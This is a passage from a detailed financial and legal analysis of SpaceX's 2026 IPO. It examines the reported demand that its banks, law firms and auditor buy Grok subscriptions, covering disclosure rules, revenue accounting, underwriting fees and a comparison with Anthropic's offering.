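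Timing wouldn't have helped PwC, because the restrictions apply throughout the "audit and professional engagement period" and a subscription bought during the IPO would fall in the middle of the engagement. The Center for Audit Quality (2021) lists a shorter look-back period for American companies filing for the first time among the SEC's changes to the rule, which makes some older dealings less of a problem. The changes also dealt with companies under common control, so buying Grok from xAI before SpaceX acquired it might have raised much the same issue.

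SpaceX had a strong reason of its own to leave PwC out of the demand. A company can't go public without accounts that an independent auditor has examined. If the SEC had decided that PwC wasn't independent, SpaceX might have needed another firm to redo three years of audits, which would have ruled out a June listing. Lawyers on both sides would have known that a few software subscriptions weren't worth that risk. PwC would also have had to tell SpaceX's audit committee in writing about any relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence, and it could have consulted the SEC's chief accountant first. It's therefore plausible that Musk's demand covered "auditors" in general terms and that somebody quietly exempted PwC. This is a guess based on the incentives, and no source describes such an exemption.

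Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act separately bars a company's officers and directors from coercing an auditor for the purpose of making the accounts materially misleading. A demand to buy Grok is coercive in the ordinary sense, but its purpose is to sell software, so the section probably doesn't apply.

### The law firms

Lawyers must follow the professional conduct rules of the states where they practise, and most states base their rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Model Rule 7.2 bars a lawyer from giving someone anything of value for recommending the lawyer's services. It mainly targets paying middlemen for referrals. New York's version also covers giving something of value to a person or organisation to "obtain employment by a client".

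Read literally, that could include buying Grok to get work from SpaceX. But a firm that pays a fair price for a working product hasn't given much away, and law firms routinely offer clients discounts to win business. It would be more serious if the firm overpaid or didn't intend to use the product. The Model Rules also restrict business deals between lawyers and their clients, but the official commentary exempts standard purchases of things the client generally sells to others. Gibson Dunn, which acted for SpaceX, could probably have subscribed without breaking any of these rules.

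Davis Polk's position was more delicate because it had to check SpaceX's claims on the underwriters' behalf. A lawyer has a conflict of interest if there is a significant risk that a personal interest will limit what the lawyer does for a client. If SpaceX could have forced Davis Polk off the deal for refusing to buy Grok, it would have had leverage over the lawyers checking its prospectus. The banks could have consented to the conflict in writing, and since they were reportedly buying Grok themselves, they might not have minded. But investors also rely on that checking, and nobody would have asked for their consent.

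### Whether the demand was fair

Even if the demand was lawful, it may still be objectionable. Engadget called it "pay-to-play", though Musk's defenders could argue that a company may hire whoever it likes. Banks win IPO work through friendships, past loans and flattering research as well as skill, so willingness to use the client's product is not the worst reason to choose one. But SpaceX's incoming shareholders had an interest in the company picking the banks that would sell its shares best. There's little sign that they lost out, since almost any company would have shortlisted the same five lead banks for an offering this large.

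The banks are also among the most sophisticated customers. A bank that spends $10 million to earn $80 million has made a good trade, and a bank that dislikes the terms can turn the work down. These are convincing reasons not to feel sorry for the banks, even if each was easier to replace than its size suggests.

This answer is less convincing for people outside the deal. Rival AI companies could lose sales to Grok without a chance to compete on quality or price, which is the harm that worried the Supreme Court in *Consolidated Foods*. The damage was probably small if the banks used several models at once. It could grow if other companies copied the tactic, because a bank with dozens of large technology clients might end up choosing its software based on which of them was planning a share sale.

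Another defence is that suppliers often use their clients' products. An advertising agency that works for a carmaker may well use that client's cars. Underwriters even benefit from the practice, since bankers who use Grok every day can better judge what the prospectus claims about it. But the custom is harmless largely because it is voluntary and cheap. It also suits an advertising agency better than an adviser whose job includes checking the client, because a bank that has told its own staff to use Grok has some reason to avoid concluding that the product is poor.

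That makes independence the most serious objection, especially for the auditor and then for the underwriters' lawyers. The objection is weaker for the banks, which investors know are paid to sell the shares, and weakest for SpaceX's own lawyers, who are meant to be on its side. A demand limited to the banks and Gibson Dunn would have been crude but fairly easy to defend. According to the Times' sources, Musk didn't limit it to them.

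### Official action by December 2026

No lawsuit, charge or investigation over the Grok demand is publicly known. SEC and FINRA inquiries usually begin in private, so one could already be under way. Antitrust plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, so a rival AI company could still bring a case if it finds evidence of a lost contract.

FINRA had to review the underwriting terms before the banks could sell the shares. Its review covered what the underwriters received, and the completed sale doesn't show that anyone told FINRA about Grok.

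On 9 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) made the most prominent official challenge to the IPO, asking the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, to delay it for reasons other than the subscription demand. Her three main concerns were the valuation, Musk's control over the company, and stock indexes that had changed their rules to admit SpaceX quickly. She also urged the SEC to examine dealings between SpaceX, xAI and Musk's other companies for misleading accounting or valuations. Two days later, SpaceX set the price at $135 a share (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026).

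## What SpaceX told investors in May and June 2026

SpaceX didn't mention Grok in the underwriting section of its prospectus, where investors would expect to read about the banks' dealings with the company. The closest reference is a sentence about underwriters that were also SpaceX customers, which could cover the Grok purchases. No description of the purchases has been found elsewhere in the filing.

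### The sentence about customers

The amended registration of 3 June has a paragraph on the underwriters' other business with SpaceX. In it, SpaceX told investors that some of the underwriters and their affiliates had been, were, and might in future be "our customers in arm's length transactions". The paragraph gave no names, products or amounts.

SpaceX was much more specific in the rest of the paragraph. It named all ten underwriters whose affiliates were lenders or agents on its bridge loan. It also listed the banks' titles on a separate credit facility, where an affiliate of Wells Fargo was a co-documentation agent. SpaceX did not say there whether Wells Fargo or any other bank bought Grok.

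SpaceX also sells satellite internet and advertising, which a bank could buy. If the banks bought Grok, as the Times reported, the sentence about customers covers those purchases. But it would also be true if one bank had bought a few Starlink dishes, so it's hardly evidence for or against the Times's report.

"Arm's length" usually means that unrelated parties bargained in their own interests, so a reader may assume the price was normal. Because the banks were unrelated to SpaceX, even a one-sided bargain might qualify. But if a bank paid more for Grok than it would have without the IPO, the phrase would give investors the wrong impression.

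The sentence already appears in SpaceX's first confidential draft, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The cover gives the submission date as 30 March, two days earlier than the press reported and four days before the Times article, so SpaceX didn't write the sentence in response to the press. SpaceX kept the wording in its second draft, on 7 May. The sentence may be standard drafting, or the lawyers may have known in March that some banks were buying Grok.

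One of the Times' sources said SpaceX had left the advisers' names off the confidential filing. The first draft has blanks where the banks' names should be, but its cover lists two law firms, Gibson Dunn and Davis Polk. The source was therefore right about the banks, but wrong about the law firms if the claim covered them. This is only slight evidence that the Times' sources knew the deal documents, because companies often leave the banks' names out of an early draft.

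Elsewhere in the underwriting section, SpaceX said it had reserved up to 5% of the offering for employees and people chosen by its executives. Those people could include "parties with whom we have a business relationship". At $135 a share, the reserved shares were worth up to $3.75 billion. A Grok customer could in principle have received some of them, but no report connects the reserved shares to Grok purchases.

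SpaceX was fairly candid about Grok in the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported that the company warned investors about a setting that allows sexual content. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, described "unvarnished disclosures" about a wide range of legal and regulatory risks. But none of the coverage of the filing reports a warning that some business customers bought Grok while they were seeking work on the IPO and might not renew afterwards.

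### What the disclosure rules required

Regulation S-K is the SEC's main list of what companies must disclose in their filings. Its Item 508 requires a company to identify each principal underwriter that has a material relationship with it and to state the nature of that relationship.

Item 508 also requires a table of the underwriters' pay, including anything that FINRA counts as compensation, a category that excludes the Grok subscriptions. The pay terms became less generous to the banks during drafting. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that in March the underwriters were also due to receive their discount on the over-allotment shares, but that SpaceX had removed the discount on those shares by 1 June.

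Two broader duties could also apply. A company must add any material facts needed to keep its required statements from misleading investors. It must also discuss known trends and unusual events that materially affect its revenue, which could include a burst of sales that depended on a one-off share offering.

All of these duties depend on what is "material". Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there's a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Times report had been public since 3 April, so SpaceX could argue that investors already knew about the demand. The obvious reply is that investors had only an account from anonymous sources, and that names and amounts from the company itself would have been new.

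An underwriter's relationship with SpaceX can be material under Item 508 even if the money is trivial to SpaceX, because the rule is partly about how far investors can trust the underwriters. By that standard, the banks' loans to SpaceX probably mattered more than their Grok subscriptions, since a lender has an interest in the borrower raising more money. SpaceX disclosed the loans by name. If the banks bought Grok freely at a normal price, the general sentence about customers was probably enough.

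The case for disclosing more is much stronger if SpaceX required the purchases, because an investor might reasonably want to know that the banks checking SpaceX's claims about Grok had to buy Grok to get the job. SpaceX could have disclosed this in one more sentence, and leaving it out carried some legal risk if the Times' sources were right.

### The AI segment's results

How much the Grok money mattered financially depends on the AI segment's results, which SpaceX first published on 20 May. The segment's operating loss rose from $1.56 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* gives a 2025 loss of $1.2 billion, but that is an adjusted figure. Adjusted figures usually leave out depreciation, a very large cost for a business that owns data centres.

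The segment's revenue was $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, barely above the 2025 quarterly average of about $800 million. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted that the $818 million was about a third less than Twitter alone had generated in an earlier quarter. TechCrunch reported that the segment spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026. The only available figure for its loss that quarter, about $2.5 billion, deserves less confidence than the others because it comes from *SpaceX IPO Date, Price, and Trading Strategy*, a guide on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

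None of these figures shows what Grok earned. Fortune (2026) quoted an outside assessment that there was "no way to isolate Grok subscription revenue" in the filing. The same assessment put the AI segment's non-advertising revenue at 6.7% of SpaceX's total. Applied to 2025 revenue, that share is about $1.25 billion, which includes X subscriptions and sales to software developers as well as Grok. This is reasonably close to the $1 billion or so that the Times' source gave for xAI's AI operations.

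The filing also revealed that Anthropic, which competes with Grok, was a far larger AI customer than any bank. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, Semafor reported. One month of those payments would roughly equal everything the AI segment earned outside advertising in 2025.

### Whether the Grok purchases were large enough to matter

Nobody has published what the banks paid, so the table compares two assumed totals. The higher is $100 million a year, with each of the five lead banks paying $20 million, and the lower is $30 million a year across the banks.

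| SpaceX figure for 2025 | Amount | $30 million as a share | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | $18.7 billion | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| AI segment revenue | $3.2 billion | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| AI segment revenue without advertising | About $1.25 billion | 2.4% | 8% |
| AI segment operating loss | $6.4 billion | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Accountants often start with the rule of thumb that an item below 5% is immaterial. On that basis, even $100 million would be immaterial to both SpaceX as a whole and its AI segment. It would matter even less once Anthropic's payments started, since they would exceed that amount in less than three days.

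In 1999, SEC staff warned companies not to rely on a percentage alone to judge whether a misstatement was material. They said a small misstatement could be material if, for example, it hid a change in a trend, turned a loss into a profit, or concerned a part of the business that management had presented as important. The Grok money couldn't have turned the AI segment's loss into a profit. But AI was central to how SpaceX presented its future, and the segment's revenue had changed so little that small amounts would be noticeable. An extra $100 million a year is $25 million a quarter, about as much as the difference between the segment's quarterly revenue in early 2026 and its 2025 average.

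The banks did not necessarily produce that difference. SpaceX would record a subscription's revenue gradually as it provided the service, and the Times reported in early April that the banks had only started to integrate Grok. Most of the revenue from their subscriptions would therefore have come after March, a period for which investors had no quarterly results before the listing.

The purchases would matter most to an investor judging whether businesses were choosing Grok. Suppose Grok's sales to businesses were $200 million a year, a figure invented for this example, and $100 million of that came from banks seeking work on the IPO. Investors could then learn little about the product from half of the apparent demand. SpaceX published no figure for business sales, so the banks' money couldn't inflate one, but investors also couldn't check how much of any growth depended on the banks.

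### How the fees and the Grok payments enter the accounts

The underwriting fee and a bank's payment for Grok affect SpaceX's accounts very differently. For example, a bank might sell $10 billion of shares for a fee of $80 million and pay $20 million in advance for a year of Grok.

1. Investors pay the bank $10 billion. The bank keeps $80 million and passes $9.92 billion to SpaceX, which adds that amount to its shareholders' equity. The fee never appears as an expense in the income statement, so it doesn't increase SpaceX's reported loss.
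2. The bank pays $20 million for Grok. SpaceX has the cash, but it also records a liability because it owes the bank a year of service.
3. Each month, SpaceX provides a twelfth of the service and moves about $1.67 million from the liability to revenue. By the end of the year, the AI segment's revenue is $20 million higher. Its operating loss is $20 million lower, less whatever it cost to run Grok for the bank.

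If the bank instead buys no Grok and charges a fee of $60 million, SpaceX still ends up with $9.94 billion in cash from the bank and its investors, but has $20 million less revenue. So a company that can persuade its banks either to cut their fees or to buy its software has a reason to prefer the software sale.

The incentive is stronger when investors value a company on its sales. At $1.75 trillion, SpaceX's valuation was about 94 times its 2025 revenue. At that ratio, $20 million of revenue corresponds to almost $1.9 billion of market value, so the form of the payment could matter more to SpaceX than its size. However, investors don't value companies so mechanically, and few would pay 94 times revenue for a subscription that might lapse after a year. No source attributes this motive to Musk.

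SpaceX also estimated that the offering would cost $55 million on top of the underwriting fee. Companies normally deduct such costs, like the fee, from the money they raise. These costs include legal and accounting work, printing and registration fees, so the law firms and the auditor were sharing a much smaller sum than the banks. Neither the auditor nor any of the law firms could easily have justified spending tens of millions of dollars on Grok for this job alone.

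#### When SpaceX would have to reduce its Grok revenue

Under ASC 606, the American accounting standard on revenue, a company that pays its own customer has to subtract the payment from its revenue unless the customer provides a distinct good or service in return. Without this rule, a company could sell software for $20 million, give the customer $20 million back and still report the full sale. If the company pays more than the customer's good or service is worth, it subtracts the excess. If it can't reasonably estimate what the good or service is worth, it subtracts the whole payment.

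A bank that underwrites the IPO and subscribes to Grok is a customer that SpaceX pays. Underwriting is a distinct service, so SpaceX can keep its Grok revenue as long as the fee isn't more than the underwriting is worth. If SpaceX had raised the fee to fund the subscription, it would have to subtract the excess from its revenue. For instance, if it paid $100 million for underwriting worth $80 million and the bank spent the extra $20 million on Grok, SpaceX would subtract that $20 million and report no revenue from the sale.

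There's little sign that this happened. The Times expected the banks to earn $500 million or more, roughly 0.7% of a $75 billion offering. The banks also gave up their fee on the over-allotment shares. Both facts suggest SpaceX was driving the fee down.

It's easier to imagine a bank overpaying for Grok to secure its place on the deal. A related standard, ASC 705-20, covers money that a company receives from its suppliers, and the banks were suppliers of underwriting. Under that standard, SpaceX could count only Grok's normal selling price as revenue and would have to treat anything above it as a reduction in the cost of underwriting. If a bank paid $20 million for subscriptions that SpaceX would sell to anyone else for $12 million, the AI segment would report $12 million in revenue. SpaceX would record the other $8 million in shareholders' equity, in effect as a cut in the underwriting fee.

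Grok's normal price is hard for outsiders to determine. At the list price of Grok Business, $20 million a year would buy about 55,600 seats, which is plausible for a bank with 200,000 employees but far too many for a trial among a few hundred. Grok Enterprise had no list price, so SpaceX's accountants would have had to compare the contract with those of similar customers. These rules depend on the price rather than the buyer's motive, so if a bank paid the normal rate for software it didn't want, the whole payment would still be revenue.

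### The objections before the listing

SpaceX's critics sent the SEC several letters about the offering in May and June. The best-known objections were about the valuation, Musk's control and the accounts, and none is known to have been about the Grok purchases.

On 6 May, the AFT (2026), an American teachers' union, told the SEC that investors might struggle to find independent research on SpaceX because 21 banks were reportedly working on the offering. It also asked the SEC to examine how SpaceX recognised revenue, citing press accounts of aggressive accounting. The Times report had come out a month earlier, and an example of banks buying the company's software would have supported both arguments, but the union didn't use it.

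SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the SEC on the same day, asking it to check SpaceX's disclosures and the independence of its auditor (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX Financials Flagged as Concern to SEC by Advocacy Group*, 2026). Binnie reported for Reuters that SOC held no SpaceX shares and was also concerned about revenue recognition and dealings between Musk's companies. A compulsory Grok subscription could raise questions about both revenue and the auditor, but the coverage of the letter doesn't mention such a requirement. In early June, SOC warned investors directly about SpaceX's valuation, transparency and governance (Barbarino, *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*, 2026).

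On 16 June, four days after the shares began trading, SOC objected that SpaceX hadn't told investors that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX had also left out a March post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC asked whether SpaceX had tested the value of xAI's assets after these events. If the Times' account is right, Musk was requiring advisers to buy Grok subscriptions at about the time he wrote that post.

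In a letter on 9 June, Senator Warren asked the SEC how it would make sure that investors received clear information about "any potential conflicts of interest among underwriting banks", the auditors' independence, and the revenue and losses of each part of SpaceX, including xAI. Her questions could cover the Grok purchases, but the letter doesn't mention them. Several of its 74 footnotes cite The New York Times, but none cites the Grok report. She asked for answers by 23 June, 11 days after SpaceX went public.

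AI safety groups led by Guidelight objected to Grok itself, warning around the time of the public filing that xAI's poor safety record could become a liability for SpaceX's investors. Other critics raised issues less related to Grok. Cummings (2026) wrote *Material Financial Risks and Disclosure Deficiencies in the SpaceX S-1 Registration Statement* for the Communications Workers of America about federal broadband subsidies. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who head three large public pension systems and offices, objected to the governance terms in *Letter to SpaceX re*.

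The critics probably had stronger arguments for delaying the IPO than a few software contracts described by anonymous sources. Musk's voting control affected every shareholder, and a dispute over the valuation involved hundreds of billions of dollars.

SEC staff, who were also reviewing the drafts, sent 56 comments in their first letter, on 24 April, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 IPOs, according to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026). The staff asked about revenue recognition and user numbers, and whether SpaceX should give more detail about the AI segment. *Post-mortem* doesn't list the Grok purchases among the main topics. After four rounds of comments, the sentence about customers was unchanged from March.

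## What the banks earned in June and what Grok cost them

SpaceX's underwriters earned about $500 million from the offering. A lead bank that spent tens of millions of dollars on Grok would have handed back a noticeable part of its share. But the banks gained other benefits from the deal that were probably worth more than the fee.

### The offering and the fees

On 11 June, SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, for $75 billion. The underwriters then exercised their over-allotment option in full, which brought the total to 638,888,888 shares, or $86.25 billion, when the sale closed on 15 June. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion, but that seems to be the net figure. In its next quarterly report, SpaceX put its net proceeds at $85.675 billion after $575 million in underwriting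 fees and other costs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026).

The banks earned $0.90 on each share in the main offering, or $500 million in all, which is 0.67% of the $75 billion raised. They earned nothing on the extra shares. At the same rate, the extra shares would have brought them another $75 million, the figure given in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Strikes Rare Deal to Pay $0 to Bankers for IPO Greenshoe* (2026).

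The costs in the quarterly report also exceed the $500 million fee by $75 million. The difference was probably for the offering's other costs, which SpaceX had estimated at $55 million in June. Readers could mistake it for a payment to the banks for the extra shares, but the prospectus ruled that out.

Outlook Business, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley earned nearly $100 million each in fees, while Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan earned $75 million each. A dozen co-managers, which had minor roles, received about $2 million each. That leaves roughly $50 million for the remaining five or six underwriters, including Barclays and Wells Fargo, so they probably earned $8 million to $10 million each. The five lead banks took about 85% of the fees.

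Before the final terms came out, Tully (2026) estimated in the Fortune article *SpaceX lowballed its bankers on fees* that the banks would share about $646 million, based on a fee of 0.75% on the whole $86 billion. The estimate was about $146 million too high. About $62 million of that was because the true rate was slightly lower, and the other $84 million was because the estimate included fees on the extra shares. Ten days before the article appeared, SpaceX had disclosed that it would pay no fee on those shares.

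Tully also expected the banks to collect the largest fees on record in dollars. They collected $500 million, less than the $550.2 million that banks earned from Visa's IPO in 2008, a figure given by Chittum (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*.

### Whether Grok was a rounding error

The banks reportedly bought Grok to work on a single deal, so it makes more sense to compare the cost with what they earned from that deal than with their budgets. Tens of millions of dollars can look small next to a large bank's budget: $20 million is roughly 0.1% of the approximately $18 billion JPMorgan budgeted for technology in 2025.

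It isn't known how much any one bank agreed to pay or for how long, so the table shows three assumed amounts, each as a share of the bank's fee.

| Grok spending per year | $100 million fee, one year | $100 million fee, three years | $75 million fee, one year | $75 million fee, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 30% | 13% | 40% |
| $20 million | 20% | 60% | 27% | 80% |
| $50 million | 50% | 150% | 67% | 200% |

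Grok's cost was close to negligible only in the cheapest cases. If "tens of millions" meant $30 million in total, and three banks split it for one year, each gave up 10% to 13% of its fee, a modest discount. A bank that signed up for three years at $20 million a year would have spent most of its fee on Grok. At $50 million a year over the same period, it would have paid SpaceX more than it earned from the offering.

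The fee is also revenue rather than profit. Large banks typically spend around 60% of their revenue on pay and other costs, so a $100 million fee might leave $40 million before tax, and one year of Grok at $20 million would take half of that. But the banks would have employed the bankers on the deal anyway, so the IPO probably added less than 60% of the fee to their costs.

Grok's price may have looked better to the banks in April than it does in hindsight. They still expected a fee on the over-allotment shares, since SpaceX's first draft included one. The Daily Upside reported that some estimates put the total fees as high as $1 billion. A bank that expected a fifth of that would have compared $20 million for Grok with $200 million in fees, but it eventually got about $100 million. Losing the fee on the extra shares cost Goldman and Morgan Stanley roughly $15 million each, which may be as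 much as a year of Grok would have cost them.

#### What $20 million would buy

A bank doesn't lose the whole price of software that its staff use. At the list price, $20 million a year buys roughly 55,600 Grok Business licences. Goldman Sachs, which has a little under 50,000 employees, could have given one to everybody and had thousands left over. The same number would cover about two-thirds of Morgan Stanley's staff, or less than a fifth of JPMorgan's.

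Large banks do give AI tools to most of their office staff, so a purchase on that scale isn't absurd, but it would be an odd first order for a product that had been on sale for about three months. If a bank paid $20 million and 5,000 people used Grok regularly, the cost would be $4,000 per user a year, about 11 times the list price.

Banks of this size would more likely have bought Grok Enterprise, which may have cost more per user, but large customers usually negotiate discounts. A bank's net cost could have been close to nothing if Grok replaced another product its staff would have used, or close to the full price if hardly anyone logged in.

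The smaller underwriters had much less to spend. Buying about 5,500 licences at the list price would have used up all of a $2 million co-manager fee.

### What else the banks gained

The most valuable part of the deal was probably control over who got the shares. SpaceX's stock rose 19.2% on its first day, to about $161. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks IPO fees, calculated that investors who bought the main offering at $135 gained $14.4 billion that day (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*). Including the over-allotment shares, the gain was about $16.6 billion.

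Some of that money returns to the banks. Hedge funds and other investors who receive underpriced shares tend to send more of their trading to the bank that allocated them, and pay commissions well above the cost of carrying out the trades. People in finance call the excess "soft dollars". Ritter's rule of thumb, as Tully reported it in June, is that about 30% of the first-day profit goes back to the banks this way. On $16.6 billion, that is about $5 billion, or ten times the underwriting fees.

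That figure is probably too high for SpaceX. Tully expected about 30% of the shares to go to retail investors, compared with 5% or less in most IPOs, and someone who buys a few shares through an app doesn't pay Goldman large commissions. The same rule gives about $3.5 billion if only institutions pay the banks back. The estimate is also a forecast based on past IPOs, and nobody has published what the banks received. Even if Ritter's rule overstates the amount by a factor of five, the commissions would still exceed the fees.

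Most of this benefit goes to the "lead left" underwriter, the bank listed at the top left of the prospectus cover. Ritter expected Goldman to decide where the vast majority of the shares went, with the other lead banks having little say over which institutions got them. So the five banks were competing for a position that only one of them could hold. If that position was worth, say, $1 billion in extra commissions, a bank should have been willing to pay $20 million for Grok to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points.

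The banks were still competing for the leading role when the Times published its report in April. On 19 May, Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Sachs Is Said to Lead SpaceX’s Mega-IPO Bank Lineup* (2026) reported that Goldman had won it. Morgan Stanley was also a lead bank, and the other three appeared in alphabetical order. Morgan Stanley was the only one of the five that Bloomberg had named as a Grok user, so buying Grok evidently didn't guarantee first place. The purchase may still have helped, and Goldman may have subscribed too. If all five subscribed, the purchases gave none of them an advantage over the others and only reduced each bank's profit on the deal.

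A bank could also lose a lot if it stayed on the deal in a smaller role. By the figures above, a lead bank earned $75 million or more, while a bookrunner outside the top five probably earned less than $10 million. Dropping from the first group to the second would therefore have cost a bank at least $65 million, slightly more than three years of Grok at $20 million a year.

#### League tables and wealthy clients

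Banks compete for places in league tables, which rank them by the value of the deals they work on or the fees they earn. A high rank helps them win the next client. Morgan Stanley led Wall Street in revenue from share sales in 2025, with almost $2 billion, according to The Daily Upside. Goldman then overtook it, with $535 million in the first quarter of 2026 to Morgan Stanley's $396 million.

Either bank would have lost substantial income by missing the SpaceX IPO. Companies around the world had raised a little over $357 billion in IPOs in 2026 by late November, according to Reuters figures quoted by EconoTimes, and SpaceX accounted for almost a quarter of that. Goldman, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had each earned more than $330 million from American IPOs before Anthropic's in November. SpaceX provided close to 30% of that income for Goldman and Morgan Stanley. *Big banks get second-quarter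 rocket fuel from SpaceX IPO* (Ni, 2026) reported a jump in investment banking income at the banks involved.

The offering also gave banks access to people who were about to become rich. Morgan Stanley ran the scheme for the shares reserved for employees and executives' contacts, who could sell them immediately. Its online brokerage, E*TRADE, also sold shares in the offering to retail customers. Many of SpaceX's existing shareholders could sell in stages from the summer. A bank that already holds someone's shares has a good chance of managing the money when they sell. These benefits are plausible, but no source puts a value on them.

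#### The bond sale of 23 June

More work followed within two weeks. On 23 June, SpaceX (2026) announced its first bond sale, borrowing $25 billion for periods of five to 30 years. Quartz (2026) reported that the managers included Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, the five banks that had led the IPO. Investors placed nearly $90 billion of orders, and SpaceX raised $5 billion more than it had first planned.

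Coverage of the bond sale doesn't include the banks' fees. A reasonable guess for a borrower with a good credit rating is 0.5%, which would be about $125 million. Split equally among five banks, that would be $25 million each, enough to cover a year of Grok at $20 million.

The bond sale also helped the banks as lenders. In March they had taken on a large exposure to one company through a bridge loan, which SpaceX planned to repay in full with the bond money. Bond investors took over that exposure by the end of June. The IPO made the bonds easier to sell, since raising $86 billion in cash had made SpaceX a safer borrower.

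With this much at stake, a bank with no use for Grok could still have had ordinary commercial reasons to buy it. The bank paid a known amount to improve its standing with a client whose future business could be worth several times as much. But the same reasoning would justify agreeing to almost any demand from Musk, up to a very high price.

### Other ways of paying for a role

Banks have long made concessions to win work on prestigious deals, usually by cutting their fees, lending the client money or both. These concessions can be much larger than the reported Grok purchases, but they draw less attention because lending and underwriting are what banks normally sell.

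The fee cut had a precedent in 2010, when the US government was selling shares in General Motors after rescuing it from bankruptcy. Ritter told Tully that Goldman Sachs was competing with W.R. Hambrecht, a small firm that had offered to auction the shares for a 0.75% fee. Goldman matched that rate to win the business. It was the lowest percentage on record for a conventional American IPO until SpaceX's.

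Underwriters normally earn 1% to 3% on offerings that raise tens of billions of dollars. On Facebook's IPO in 2012 and Uber's in 2019, they earned between 1.1% and 1.3%. At 1.1%, SpaceX would have paid $825 million on its main offering, $325 million more than it did. Part of that gap reflects SpaceX's size, because selling five times as many shares doesn't take five times as much work. Still, the banks probably gave SpaceX more by accepting a low fee than by subscribing to Grok, unless the Grok contracts were large and ran for several years.

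The demand for subscriptions looks slightly puzzling, because if Musk could get $325 million off the fee, he hardly needed $20 million from each bank for software. He most likely valued the customers and the revenue more than the cash.

#### Loans to Musk's companies

The banks' most expensive favour to Musk may have been lending him the money to buy Twitter. Banks that finance a takeover normally sell the debt to investors soon afterwards. But after Musk's $44 billion purchase, which he announced in April 2022, a group led by Morgan Stanley did not sell its $13 billion of debt until early 2025, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*.

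Each 1% fall in that debt's value would have cost the banks $130 million in total, more than Morgan Stanley's whole fee from SpaceX's IPO. They also couldn't use the money for other loans in the meantime. The banks presumably expected to sell the debt quickly when they agreed to lend, so the loan was as much a bad bet as a gift to Musk. There are no reports that Musk promised them IPO work in return. But Morgan Stanley maintained the relationship and later advised SpaceX on buying xAI, so its patience may well have counted in its favour.

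SpaceX's bridge loan is a closer comparison because it came just before the IPO. SpaceX borrowed $20 billion to pay off existing lenders after the merger with xAI. The loan carried an interest rate of 4.58% at the end of March, while the bonds that replaced it paid between 5.35% and 6.65%. The gap doesn't prove that the banks lent cheaply, since short loans usually cost less than long ones. But a loan this large is an easy way for a bank to do a client a favour, because a discount of a tenth of a percentage point would save the client $20 million a year and hardly anyone outside the deal would notice it.

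Private Banker International, citing the Financial Times, reported that JPMorgan, Citigroup and Barclays expected prominent roles in Anthropic's IPO after also lending to the company. In August, before its own public filing, Anthropic was about to complete a credit facility of more than $10 billion, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

All of these concessions use services that banks already sell. The Grok demand instead required the banks to become customers of the company and bring its product into their offices. A bank can judge what a loan or a fee cut costs it, and neither requires its staff to work differently. With Grok, a bank also had to consider confidentiality, security and whether the software was any good.

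### The comparison with Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 in an offering very similar to SpaceX's. It was slightly larger, with 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.34 billion. The same five banks worked on both offerings, but SpaceX divided the fees among them more evenly.

| | SpaceX, June | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Main offering | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
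| Total underwriting fee | $500 million | $550 million |
| Fee as a share of the main offering | 0.67% | 0.68% |
| Fee on over-allotment shares | None | None |
| Goldman Sachs | About $100 million | $113 million |
| Morgan Stanley | About $100 million | $113 million |
| JPMorgan | About $75 million | About $55 million |
| Citigroup | About $75 million | About $55 million |
| Bank of America | About $75 million | About $16.5 million |

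Chittum estimated the Anthropic figures for JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America from the number of shares each bank agreed to underwrite. Bank of America's position changed the most. It earned as much as JPMorgan from SpaceX but less than a third as much from Anthropic, so the client's choice of roles can greatly affect a bank's earnings even when the bank is certain to take part.

Tully reported in November that the two fee rates are the lowest Ritter has seen. If SpaceX had secretly raised the banks' fees to pay for their Grok subscriptions, its rate should have been higher than Anthropic's, but it was slightly lower. The banks seem to have paid for Grok out of fees that were already very low. After subtracting that spending, SpaceX's effective rate was about 0.63% if the banks spent $30 million in total, or 0.53% if they spent $100 million.

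This comparison is imperfect because Anthropic negotiated its fee later, when its advisers already knew what SpaceX had paid. Anthropic may have copied SpaceX's terms, including the lack of a fee on over-allotment shares. If so, its rate doesn't show what SpaceX would have paid without the Grok purchases. But it does suggest that a company could get such a low fee without making its banks buy software.

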